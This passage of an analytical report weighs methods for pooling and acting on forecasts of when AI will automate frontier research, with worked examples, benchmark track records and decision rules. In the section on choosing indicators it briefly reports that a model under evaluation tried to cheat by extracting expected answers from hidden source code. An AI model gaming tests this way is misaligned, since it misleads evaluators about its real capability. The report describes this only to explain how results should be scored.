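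Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, assume only that each forecaster is calibrated. This can be enough to show that the average forecast is wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain on each day in the first two-thirds of a period and 2/3 after that. Another gives 2/3 in the first third and 1/3 after that. If both are calibrated, it must rain on two-thirds of the days in the first third and two-thirds of the days in the last third. It must also rain on only 1/3 of the days in the first and middle thirds combined, because the first forecaster gives 1/3 for all of them, so it can never rain in the middle third. Both forecasters give 1/3 for those days, so their average is 1/3 when the correct forecast is zero.

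Calibration usually leaves several possibilities open, so Guo and colleagues look for the decisions with the best guaranteed payoff across all of them. An organisation can learn these decisions from the pattern of forecasts alone, if that pattern is stable. This would help with questions about AI, where outcomes are often known too late. But someone still has to know that the forecasters are calibrated, and calibration has no direct meaning for a single event.

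### Whether to plan for the worst correlation

The guarantee of 1/4 describes the organisation's situation poorly, because it depends on evidence that is uninformative when each forecaster's part is considered alone but conclusive when the parts are combined. If nobody could be more than 80% sure about 2028 even with all of today's evidence, always saying 50% would have a regret of at most 0.3² = 0.09. The organisation would then have much less to lose from not knowing the correlation, although 50% would be no better as a forecast.

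Rules that protect against the worst case can also do worse under ordinary conditions. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) finds that combined forecasts can improve when forecasters give somewhat too little weight to the starting probability. Suppose two forecasters start at odds of 0.25, and their separate evidence multiplies the odds by 6 and by 4. The correct combined odds are 0.25 × 6 × 4 = 6. If each forecaster gives the starting log odds half their proper weight, they report odds of 3 and 2, which multiply to 6. Forecasters who update correctly would report 1.5 and 1, and the organisation would need to know the starting odds to recover the correct answer.

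Kong and colleagues then collected people's predictions on a very large set of these problems. Some participants ignored the starting probability, some used it correctly, and others gave it too much weight or reported it as their prediction. Across the whole sample, the plain average was more accurate than the elaborate rules designed for people who ignore the starting probability, though some of those rules did better among the participants who ignored it. A rule with a better worst-case guarantee can therefore be less accurate for an organisation's actual forecasters.

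Worst-case reasoning is more appropriate if someone is choosing the forecasters to mislead the organisation, or if the organisation is writing a rule that many offices will apply to sources it can't inspect. It is also easier to defend when guarding against the worst case gives up little. In the medical example, relying on the cough alone gives up 0.25 if the symptoms are independent and avoids a possible loss of 1.

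An intermediate approach is to limit the correlation to a plausible range and take the worst case within it. De Oliveira and colleagues credit Levy and Razin's 2020 work with studying such limited uncertainty. Levy and Razin consider the worst correlation after the forecasts have arrived, which is closer to the situation of an organisation that already has four forecasts. De Oliveira and colleagues consider it before the forecasts arrive, which suits a guideline written in advance.

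Even a wide range of probabilities can settle a decision. In the earlier calculation that combined all four forecasters' evidence, the probability falls below the precaution's 20% threshold only if the correlation between A, B and C exceeds about 0.83. The organisation can therefore focus on whether those three have almost no evidence besides METR's measurements.

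## Can nearer questions about AI show whom to trust?

AI will take over frontier research once or not at all, but A and D also disagree about what will happen in the meantime. If companies will no longer need human researchers by the end of 2028, benchmark scores, revenues and the length of task that AI can complete should be higher in 2027 than they would otherwise be. The organisation can ask its forecasters about these indicators and give more weight to those who predict them well. This helps only to a limited extent, because most indicators of AI progress rise or stall together and nearly all forecasters have recently been wrong about them in the same direction.

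### How one result moves the weights

Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of two forecasters' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. Suppose A gives a 75% chance that METR's task length will pass some threshold by the end of 2027, and D gives 50%. If it does, the result favours A by 1.5 to 1. An organisation that began by weighting the two equally would raise A's weight to 60%, and the combined forecast for the end of human research would rise from 32.5% to 38%. If the task length falls short, the result favours D by 2 to 1, because D gave that result a 50% chance and A gave it 25%.

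When the indicator is a number, the organisation compares how much probability each forecaster put near the result. Suppose A expects a task length of 32 hours and D expects 2 hours. Both use a normal distribution on a scale of doublings, with a standard deviation of two doublings. If the result is 16 hours, A is off by one doubling and D by three, which favours A by 2.7 to 1. If both had used a standard deviation of one doubling, the same result would favour A by 55 to 1.

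Overconfident forecasters therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is, and overconfidence about AI is common. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

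### Ten results with one cause

Suppose that ten indicators each favour A over D by 1.5 to 1. If the results were independent, the organisation should multiply the ratios and favour A by 58 to 1. But a general speed-up in AI would push all ten the same way. The effective-number formula used earlier for forecasters can roughly correct for this. At a correlation of 0.5, ten indicators are worth about 1.8 independent ones, so together they favour A by about 2 to 1 (1.5 to the power of 1.8).

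The table shows the result for other correlations. The last column gives the linear pool of A's 60% and D's 5% for the end of 2028 when the two start with equal weights.

| Correlation between indicators | Effective number | Ratio in favour of A | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 58 to 1 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 to 1 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 to 1 | 39% |
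| 1 | 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 38% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent evidence, so an organisation that can't estimate the correlation precisely still knows that 58 to 1 is far too high.

The discount is a heuristic. Bayes' rule requires the probability each forecaster gave to all ten results together, but organisations usually ask about them one at a time. The discount is exact if the indicators are normally distributed with equal variances, every pair has the same correlation, and A's and D's expectations differ by the same amount on each indicator. Otherwise, it can give too much credit to the forecaster who is ahead.

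For example, suppose progress is either fast or slow, and each indicator has an 86% chance of happening if progress is fast and 14% if it is slow. A gives fast progress a 64% chance, and D gives it 36%. A therefore gives each indicator a 60% chance and D gives it 40%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, and any two indicators have a correlation of about 0.5. If all ten happen, progress has clearly been fast, and the correct ratio is 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1. More indicators could not raise the ratio above that, because A and D disagree only about whether progress will be fast. The discount gives 2.1 to 1 for ten indicators and would approach 2.25 to 1 for very many.

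Another way to avoid overreacting is to raise every likelihood (the probability a forecaster gave to the result) to a power below one. The effective-number discount is equivalent to using a power of 1/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], which is 0.18 for ten indicators with a correlation of 0.5. Unlike that power, a fixed power doesn't shrink as results accumulate, so the organisation would still become nearly certain, but after more results. With a power of 0.5, ten indicators favour A by 7.6 to 1 and twenty by 58 to 1.

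In online learning, this power is called the learning rate, and lowering it weakens the guarantee on regret, which is the combined forecast's total loss beyond that of the best forecaster. With four forecasters and log loss, a rate of 0.18 raises the limit on regret from 1.39 to 7.6 nats. An organisation should therefore use the full likelihoods if it wants to stay close to its best forecaster over hundreds of varied questions, and the discount if it wants to know whom to trust about 2028.

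### Track records on AI

The longest-running test with a careful design is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and wrote out their reasoning, with financial incentives to be accurate. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. To qualify, a system had to, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it. During the tournament, the spread of estimates for this date fell by 38% among superforecasters but rose by 35% among AI experts.

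The institute has since scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Three of them asked about benchmark scores, and another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Although the superforecasters had converged during the tournament, on average they had given a 9.7% chance to what happened, compared with 24.6% from AI experts.

If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. That is still a reason to prefer the experts on AI benchmarks, but a weak one on anything else. The institute also found no clear relationship between a forecaster's short-run accuracy and their view of long-run existential risk. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree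 about whether powerful AI would escape human control, and then we can't use the scores to tell which of them is right about control.

More recently, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI progress with his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, researchers and company leaders (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, which in 2026 gave 2050 as its median date for AGI.

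| Indicator | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task length at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most of the panel) | Reached in April 2026 |
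| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who had stretched the leaders' "six months" to between six and eighteen months would have done well. This is useful evidence, but it covers a single period of fast progress, when anyone who always predicts enormous improvement will look good, whether or not they know anything. Company leaders have inside information, but they also have a commercial interest in predicting fast progress.

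The AI Futures Project grades its own *AI 2027* scenario by how fast events have moved relative to the scenario. In early 2026, it put the pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and by August Lifland and colleagues had raised this to 70–90%. At 65%, a development that takes one year in the scenario takes about eighteen months in reality. But revenue was ahead of the scenario. Todd points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. An overall pace therefore depends on how the grader weighs predictions that came true early against those that are late.

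Other records are more favourable to forecasters, or at least less one-sided. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an older survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and judged the forecasts as a whole "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that participants in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

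Some published records are hard to use because they lack probabilities. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without knowing the probability its writers gave each prediction, readers can't tell whether 33 hits is a good result. It would be poor if the writers had considered every prediction nearly certain, and excellent if they had considered each one unlikely.

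### When nearly everyone errs in the same direction

Moving weight between forecasters can't correct an error that they all make. If A gave a result a 10% chance, D gave it 5%, and it happened, that favours A by 2 to 1. But since both thought the result unlikely, the organisation should also wonder whether either of them understands the subject.

METR's November report on Anthropic was a surprise of this kind. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The AI Futures Project's models had given the reported speed-up less than a 4% chance.

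Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because that implied slower growth than was typical of the first set. The procedure is Bayes' rule applied to many runs of one model instead of to four forecasters. But if a result had a very low probability under the model, the model may be wrong, and then the runs that match the result may not be a good guide to what follows. The group looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions. They also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

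An organisation that sees such an error can adjust its pooled forecast. Suppose that events to which its forecasters gave a 30% chance happened half the time. Their odds of 0.43 should have been 1, so they were too low by a factor of 2.3. If the organisation multiplies the odds of its group-weighted forecast of 27.5% by that factor, it gets 47%. If it trusts the correction only halfway and uses the square root of the factor, it gets 37%.

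The organisation has good reasons not to apply the whole correction. The misses since 2024 mostly share one cause. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of the previous year would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Dozens of forecasts that failed for this reason amount to little more than one mistake about the trend. Todd also says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. If A, B and C have likewise learned from their misses, their current forecasts already include the correction, and the organisation would be applying it twice.

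Forecasters' errors also vary with the kind of question. They have underestimated benchmark results and revenue, but Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. Whether companies stop using human researchers depends partly on AI capability and partly on how organisations work, which changes more slowly. A correction based on mathematics benchmarks should therefore apply less strongly to the 2028 question than to another benchmark.

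But some forecasters seem to learn too slowly. Mowshowitz complains that many of the revisions after METR's report should have come months earlier, since the AI companies had already described their pace of development. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A forecaster who uses all available evidence should not be able to predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later. If D has revised upwards five times in a row, the organisation may reasonably raise D's forecast by part of the expected sixth revision before D does.

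A partial shift of the pooled forecast makes sense for this organisation only if its own forecasters' records show the same error after their latest revisions. It should also publish the unshifted forecast, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the correction.

### The dispute over task-length charts

A and D disagree partly because they trust different indicators. The AI Futures Project has relied heavily on METR's task lengths, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the project describing them as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The task length at 80% success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. No other measure of AI has covered so much progress on a single, easily interpreted scale.

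Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He estimates from company records that AI completes 80% of tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and on Epoch AI's capability index are 41 times higher than his Google figure and 33 times higher than his OpenAI figure. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

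Part of this gap comes from how METR measures length. It times generally skilled people, while an expert who knows the project might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and adds that *AI 2027* expected such a gap, but factors of 33 and 41 are well above ten. A fixed gap would delay A's forecast without refuting the method behind it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or twenty months if task length doubles every four months.

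The more serious claim is that the gap is growing. According to Naam, OpenAI's task length at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts imply. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If each doubling of a task's length lowers the log odds of success by a fixed amount, a curve through the two published rates for each month gives the lengths in the last two rows.

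| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate, but the length at 80% hardly grew. OpenAI's internal version of the capability index has been rising by 16.4 points a year, and Naam reports that each doubling of METR's task length at 80% has accompanied a rise of about five points. At that rate, the 80% length should have grown nearly fourfold over these seven months. The 80% estimates are less reliable than the 50% ones because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the published figures. Still, they fit Naam's view that reliable work is improving slowly, while the 50% figures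 support the view that the range of tasks AI can sometimes do is expanding quickly.

Which of these matters more depends on who can tell when the AI has failed. If another AI system can spot the failures cheaply, a company can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that works, so 50% success may be enough. If only a person can spot them, the company still needs people to check the work. Critics of the chart often make a related point, as when Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and notes that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success.

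METR's latest results suggest that judgement is still a weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports D's view of where AI stands today, though it doesn't show how long the weakness will last.

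The chart has other problems as an indicator. *How to game the METR plot* argues that results in an important part of the range depend on only a few tasks, whose topics are public, so a company could train its models on similar ones. The AI Futures Project now doubts the method too. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that forecasting from task length has "huge weaknesses", partly because an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite length. They prefer to measure coding uplift, but much of the evidence for it comes from surveys of AI companies' staff, who may exaggerate.

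Company records have weaknesses too. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff now assign harder tasks, the success rates understate progress. The success rates also include tasks that needed human help. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Naam's case also includes little from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

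METR's finding at Anthropic seems to favour A, but it rests on the same kind of measurement that Naam criticises. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier comparison period may also have been unusually slow. METR added that the estimate could instead be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

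Company records are closer to the 2028 event than any benchmark, because the question is about what happens inside companies. If a company publishes results for a fixed mix of tasks over several years, those records should count for more than METR's chart. Until then, neither A nor D has a clearly better indicator, and the organisation would benefit from using both.

### Choosing indicators in advance

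The organisation should record every forecast before the result is known, as a probability with a date. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks with 50% success by August. That did not happen. Task length was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not dramatically so. His expectation was useful because it was definite enough to check, whereas almost any result would have fitted "rapid progress".

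The rules for deciding the answer need to be just as definite. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the task length of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. If A counts those attempts as successes and D counts them as failures, both can claim to have been right. Honest revisions to the data can also change a forecast's score. After publishing its comparison, Epoch AI updated the 2025 result for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the 60% forecast. The organisation should say in advance which source it will use and on what day it will read the figure.

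Threshold questions also avoid a problem with measuring the size of a forecast's error. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has a true interval scale, on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement. An error of ten points on a benchmark may therefore be large or trivial. A question such as "Will the score exceed 80% by June?" has a yes-or-no answer, so the organisation can score the forecasters' probabilities without deciding how much improvement ten points represent.

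An indicator is useful only if the forecasters disagree about it. If A gives a 62% chance and D gives 58%, either answer will leave the weights almost unchanged. If A is right, one question on which A says 50% and D says 10% should provide, on average, about as much evidence as four independent questions on which they say 75% and 50%. The organisation can find such questions by asking each forecaster what would most surprise them in the next year. It should also look for questions whose answers have different causes. Success rates on a fixed set of research tasks, hiring of new researchers and the approval of laws that require human oversight are less likely to move together than three coding benchmarks.

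Finally, each forecaster should state how the indicator would change their forecast of the final event. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI's agents will succeed on 80% of tasks lasting four to eight hours by the end of 2027. A gives this a 50% chance, and would forecast an 80% chance of the end of human research by 2028 if it happens and 40% if it doesn't. D gives it a 10% chance, and would forecast 25% if it happens and just under 3% if it doesn't. These answers are consistent with their current forecasts of 60% for A and 5% for D.

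If the agents reach 80%, the result favours A by 5 to 1. An organisation that had given A and D equal weight should then forecast 71%. If it updated the weights but kept the old forecasts of 60% and 5%, it would get 51%, because it would miss the increase in both forecasts. If the agents fall short, the combined forecast drops to 16%, below the 20% at which the earlier precaution becomes worth taking. The organisation therefore knows a year ahead which result would change its decision.

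## When should an organisation hedge its plans instead of averaging its forecasts?

Averaging forecasts may not be enough for an organisation to choose between plans, because a difference of a few percentage points can reverse the choice. Suppose the organisation must divide a budget between two plans. The early plan pays for emergency security and extra staff, and is worth 10 if AI carries out all frontier research without human researchers by the end of 2028. The late plan pays for training and new institutions, and is worth 6 if that does not happen. Each plan is worth 0 otherwise.

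If returns are proportional to spending, half the budget buys half of a plan's value. Let *p* be the probability of the event and *x* the early plan's share of the budget. The expected payoff is

10*px* + 6(1 − *p*)(1 − *x*).

The organisation should put its whole budget on the early plan if 10*p* is greater than 6(1 − *p*), which means a probability above 37.5%, and on the late plan if the probability is lower. The linear pool of the four forecasts is 38.75%, which favours the early plan, but the logarithmic pool is 32.4%, which favours the late one. If 32.4% is right, choosing the early plan gives an expected payoff of 3.24 instead of 4.06, a loss of 20%.

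### Diminishing returns

Returns usually diminish, because an organisation funds its best projects first. Suppose a plan's value grows with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the budget buys half the value. The expected payoff becomes

10*p*√*x* + 6(1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*),

and it is highest when

*x*/(1 − *x*) = [10*p* / (6(1 − *p*))]².

The early plan's share is then 53% under the linear pool and 39% under the logarithmic pool. Each split gives the highest expected payoff under its pool, even if the organisation is not especially cautious and trusts the forecasts.

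Diminishing returns also make the choice of pooling rule matter less. If the 32.4% forecast is right, giving the early plan 53% of the budget instead of 39% lowers the expected payoff by only about 1%, because the payoff changes very little near its peak. Large disagreements still matter, because following D when A is right loses more than half of the expected payoff. Someone who believed only A would give the early plan 86% of the budget, while someone who believed only D would give it less than 1%.

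How quickly returns diminish depends partly on what others fund. A small organisation in a large field may have little effect on the returns to either plan, so it can sensibly specialise while the field stays diversified. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* recommends that people specialise even when they share the same forecast. It advises staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs to concentrate on early arrival, and people still at school to concentrate on later dates.

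### Two rules that need no single probability

An organisation that does not trust any pooled forecast can look for a budget that does tolerably well whichever forecaster is right. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) compares two common ways to choose such a budget, one based on regret and the other on the worst payoff.

Decision regret is the payoff the best action would have earned, given what happened, minus the payoff of the action taken. With proportional returns and a share *x* of the budget going to the early plan, the organisation's regret is 10(1 − *x*) if the event happens by 2028 and 6*x* if it does not. The minimax regret budget makes the larger of these as small as possible, which happens when they are equal, at *x* = 10/16. The early plan then gets 62.5% of the budget, and the regret is 3.75 either way.

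*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a general formula for how far splitting the budget can reduce the largest possible regret. If one all-or-nothing choice could cause a regret of *M* and the other a regret of *N*, the best mixture of the two reduces the largest regret to *MN*/(*M* + *N*). In the example, where the two regrets are 10 and 6, this is 60/16, or 3.75, compared with 6 for the better all-or-nothing choice.

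The other rule maximises the worst expected payoff across the forecasters' range of probabilities, here 5% to 60%. If the early plan gets a 37.5% share, it yields 3.75 if the event happens, and the late plan yields 3.75 if it does not, so the expected payoff is the same at every probability. A larger share for the early plan lowers the expected payoff if D is right, and a smaller share lowers it if A is right.

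| Early plan's share | Payoff if the event happens | Payoff if it does not | Largest regret | Expected payoff at 38.75% | Expected payoff at 32.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3.88 | 3.24 |
| 62.5% (minimax regret) | 6.25 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.55 |
| 37.5% (best worst case) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 10 | 3.68 | 4.06 |

The two rules still give different allocations when returns diminish. With square-root returns, minimax regret allocates 60% to the early plan and the worst-case rule allocates 26%. An organisation therefore has to decide whether to limit its largest possible regret or improve its worst possible outcome.

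The case for minimax regret is that it does not count losses the organisation cannot prevent. Suppose an early event would be a disaster under any plan, with the early plan worth 1 and the late plan worth 0. If the event does not come early, the early plan is worth 10 and the late plan 20. An organisation that had to choose one plan and cared only about the worst payoff would take the early plan, gaining 1 if the event comes early but giving up 10 if it does not. Under minimax regret, it would choose the late plan.

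Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make this argument about infrastructure, where planners often cannot agree on probabilities for events decades away. In their small test with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1, minimising the largest regret led to an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for minimising the largest cost. The British electricity system operator uses minimax regret each year to decide which network projects to start. Manski and two colleagues have applied it to climate policy, treating each credible climate model as possibly correct.

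A small maximum regret is also attractive because it means a decision is close to the best one in every possible state, as *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) points out. But the guarantee is weak if even the smallest achievable maximum regret is large. In the budget example it is 3.75, and if the event does not happen, the organisation will have given up more than 60% of what it could have had.

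The worst-case rule suits an organisation that must deliver something whatever happens. A ministry that keeps essential services running may care more about guaranteeing a payoff of at least 3.75 than about how much better another budget would have done. The forecasts still affect the rule's choice. If D withdrew, the range would shrink to 40–60%, and the rule would put everything on the early plan.

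### The list of options and scenarios

Adding an option that nobody will choose can change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose a department proposes a gamble that gains 11 if the event does not happen by 2028 and loses 12 if it does. At either pooled probability, one of the existing plans has a higher expected payoff than the gamble. But the gamble raises the best possible payoff without the event from 6 to 11, which increases the early plan's regret in that case. Under minimax regret, the early plan's share then falls from 62.5% to 31.25%, the late plan gets the rest, and the gamble gets nothing. Under the worst-case rule, the early plan's share stays at 37.5%.

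Economists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, minimax regret selects only project Y when a planner can choose from projects X, Y and Z. If Z is removed, the rule selects both X and Y, even though it hadn't selected Z before. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives another case where removing one option breaks a tie between two others, and notes that this never happens under the worst-case rule.

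One reply is that the gamble is relevant, because if it is available, an organisation that prepares for an early event gives up a chance of 11. Counting the gamble is reasonable if it is genuine, but letting extra options affect the result also makes the rule easy to manipulate. Anderson and Zachary prove that somebody can make any option win, provided it is the cheapest in at least one scenario, by inventing a suitable extra option. A department that wants money for the late plan therefore has a reason to propose an extravagant option. The organisation can protect itself by fixing the list of options before it calculates any regrets, then checking whether removing any one of the rejected options changes the result.

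Minimax regret also depends on which scenarios are listed. When a planner has only one number to choose, such as a budget share, at most two scenarios determine the answer under Anderson and Zachary's conditions. Adding a scenario in which the event comes within months and the early plan is worth 30 raises that plan's share to 83%, however unlikely the scenario is. The organisation avoids choosing probabilities, but its choice of scenarios can affect the plan in much the same way.

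Anderson and Zachary's remedy is to allow partial judgements about probability. For example, the organisation might judge only that the extreme scenario is no more likely than the ordinary early one. The worst case it then has to consider is an even mixture of the two. The early plan is worth 20 on average in that mixture, and its share falls from 83% to 77%.

The result also depends on what counts as a "state". The calculation so far compares the organisation with somebody who knew whether the event would happen. Another option is to compare it with somebody who knew only which forecaster had the right probability. That person would expect 6 if A were right and 5.7 if D were right. With this comparison, the budget with the smallest maximum shortfall gives the early plan 41% instead of 62.5%. This comparison may be fairer to the planner, since nobody could have known the outcome in advance.

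### What these rules ignore

A Bayesian, who would choose the plan with the highest expected payoff under one set of probabilities, can object that both rules ignore most of the information in the forecasts. Minimax regret gave the early plan 62.5% without using any forecasts, so it would give the same share if all four forecasters said 1%. The worst-case rule uses only the highest and lowest forecasts. If 99 forecasters said 60% and one said 5%, it would still give the early plan 37.5%, although the average forecast would be above 59%.

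Savage and later theorists showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain apparently reasonable conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Anderson and Zachary prove a related result for rules that choose among at least three options using only their regrets. If such a rule is continuous, never favours higher regrets and is unaffected by irrelevant alternatives, it must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

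An organisation can check a plan by working out what probability would make it the best choice. With square-root returns, giving the early plan 60% is best only for someone who thinks the event has a 43% chance, while giving it 26% is best only for someone who thinks the chance is 26%. An organisation that considers 43% far too high should hesitate before following minimax regret, even if it can't say exactly what the right probability is.

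The Bayesian objection does not rule out hedging. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) shows that even a decision-maker with definite probabilities will generally split the treatment if large regrets count more than proportionally. If the organisation squares its regret before averaging, the early plan's share with proportional returns is

100*p* / [100*p* + 36(1 − *p*)].

The rule gives 64% with the linear pool and 57% with the logarithmic pool. It would give 13% with D's forecast alone, so its result still depends on the evidence. The rule suits an organisation that would find one severe mistake worse than several small ones.

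Another compromise is to keep several probabilities but weight them by credibility. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) multiplies the expected regret under each probability by its weight. If the organisation gives A, B and C a weight of 1 and D a weight of 0.8, the early plan's share rises from 62.5% to 79%. A modest reduction in D's weight therefore has a large effect, and the organisation has no record from which to estimate that weight.

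### Bargaining between views

An organisation could also set its budget by imagining a negotiation between advocates of its conflicting views. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) develops this idea for someone unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory's advocate gets bargaining power in proportion to the person's confidence in that theory. Each theory's gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if negotiations fail. The agreed outcome maximises the product of these gains, each raised to the power of the person's confidence in that theory.

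In the budget example, let one side believe that the event will happen by 2028 and the other that it will not. If the disagreement point gives each side its worst available outcome, they choose the budget that maximises

(10*x*)^*p* × [6(1 − *x*)]^(1 − *p*).

The solution is *x* = *p*. The early plan gets 38.75% under the linear pool and 32.4% under the logarithmic pool. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that this kind of bargain always divides two opposed options according to confidence. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) describes a more direct version, in which each moral theory receives resources in proportion to one's confidence in it and can then trade with the others.

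Unlike averaging, bargaining ignores the size of the stakes. If the early plan were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the bargain would be the same, while maximising expected value would mean putting everything into the early plan at any probability above 0.6%. Ignoring the stakes protects the organisation from a faction that exaggerates the benefits of its own plan, but it also means that a real thousandfold difference would not change the bargain.

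The contrast is clearer if the four forecasters bargain directly. A, B and C all want the whole budget on the early plan, since their forecasts exceed 37.5%, and D wants it all on the late plan. With equal bargaining power, they agree to give the early plan 75%. Bargaining gives C as much influence as D, even though moving the entire budget from the late plan to the early one would raise C's expected payoff by only 0.4 and lower D's by 5.2. Averaging takes account of these amounts.

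The result of bargaining also depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if negotiations fail. If failure meant keeping last year's budget, any change that helped one side would hurt the other, so last year's split would stay. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected value. The case for bargaining is even weaker when people disagree only about dates, because they can measure the payoffs in a common unit, which rival moral theories may not have. Bargaining is more useful when departments also disagree about what the plans are worth.

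Under the bargaining model, it does make sense to look for a compromise that both sides like. Suppose the organisation finds a third plan with 70% of the early plan's value if the event happens (7) and 70% of the late plan's value if it does not (4.2). The bargainers would spend the whole budget on it whenever the weight on early arrival is between 30% and 70%. Its expected value is also higher under both pooled forecasts, at 5.3 and 5.1 compared with about 4 for the better of the original plans, so finding such a plan would help far more than refining the forecast.

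### Waiting, small steps and triggers

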